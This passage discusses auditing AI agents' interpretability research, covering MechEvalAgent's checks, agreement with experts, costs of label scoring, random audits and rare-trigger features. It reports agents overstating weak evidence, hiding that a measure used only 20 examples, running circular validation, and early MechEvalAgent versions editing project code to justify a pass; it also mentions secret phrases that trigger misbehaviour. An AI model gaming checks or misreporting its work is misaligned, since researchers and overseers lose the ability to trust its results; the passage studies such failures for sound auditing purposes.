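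Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago has built an agent that audits the research itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe this agent, MechEvalAgent, which reads a project's report and also runs its code. It makes three kinds of check:

- Coherence: whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree with one another.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a new session of the same model can get the same results from the plan and code without seeing the report.
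- Generalisability: whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of missing packages or code that crashed, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. One agent wrote in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" its proposed circuit, although the circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's original performance. Another agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention it. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an earlier version, Tan (2025) described an agent whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list of components it had started with.

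MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 they had missed. Versions that couldn't run code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, which is good evidence that auditors should run code and not just read papers. The comparison with people is less even, because MechEvalAgent examined each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, while a single person examined it once. Those people also co-wrote the study.

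These checks would catch many faults that the seven steps assume are absent, such as a bug in the scoring program. They are weaker against circularity. If an agent writes twelve sentences about doses and reports that the feature fires on all of them, its code matches its plan and a second run gives the same result. Testing on new data addresses circularity better, but MechEvalAgent reads the findings before it chooses the new data and gets up to three tries to identify a suitable model or dataset, so its choices can miss the same cases the original agent missed.

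An auditor could combine the two approaches by running the coherence check on the log from step 2 and the reproducibility check on the scores from step 5. The auditor should also lock the files, because early versions of MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source code to justify a pass. Tan said in the talk that his group did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. They could start by planting circular analyses in otherwise sound projects and counting how many it finds.

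### Cost, rare triggers and exploration

This procedure is hard to justify for millions of features, because it is expensive and few people will ever read the labels. Paulo and colleagues estimated in 2024 that detection scoring with an open-weight model costs $588 for 100,000 features, at 100 passages each. At that price, scoring 400 passages three times, once each with the agent's explanation, the baseline label and a shuffled explanation, costs about 7 cents per feature, or $70,000 for a million.

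A random audit is much cheaper. Testing 400 random features gives the share of failed labels to within about 5 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand features or ten million, and the scoring would cost about $28. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a set fraction of explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. The blinding is a good idea, but 5% of a million is 50,000 reviews, and an audit's accuracy depends on the number of features it covers and hardly at all on the fraction.

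The null networks cost more because the whole agent has to run again. At the rate Parkhamchuk and Payne paid, running the agent on 400 null features would cost roughly $160 to $680.

An audit shows how many labels are wrong, but not which ones. If a decision depends on a particular feature, somebody has to test that feature.

Another objection is that natural text may not contain the inputs that matter most. A feature might respond only to a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. Even ordinary features can activate rarely. In Paulo and colleagues' ten million tokens of web text, 15% of the features in one large autoencoder never activated. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, that fell to 1%, so changing the source of the text can solve much of the problem.

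For the rest, researchers can add a set of texts that an agent or a person writes to look for rare triggers. They should declare the set in advance, describe how they made it and report its results separately. For the dose feature, it might contain prescriptions for animals and doses in other languages. Pooling these texts with the natural passages would make the weights meaningless, because nobody knows how common such texts are. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also warn against relying on generated inputs alone, because such inputs favour explanations that are too narrow.

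These rules apply only to the final test, so they need not discourage exploration. A surprising result from before the freeze is still worth publishing if researchers label it exploratory and report how many things the agent tried. Others can then decide whether to test it on a confirmation set.
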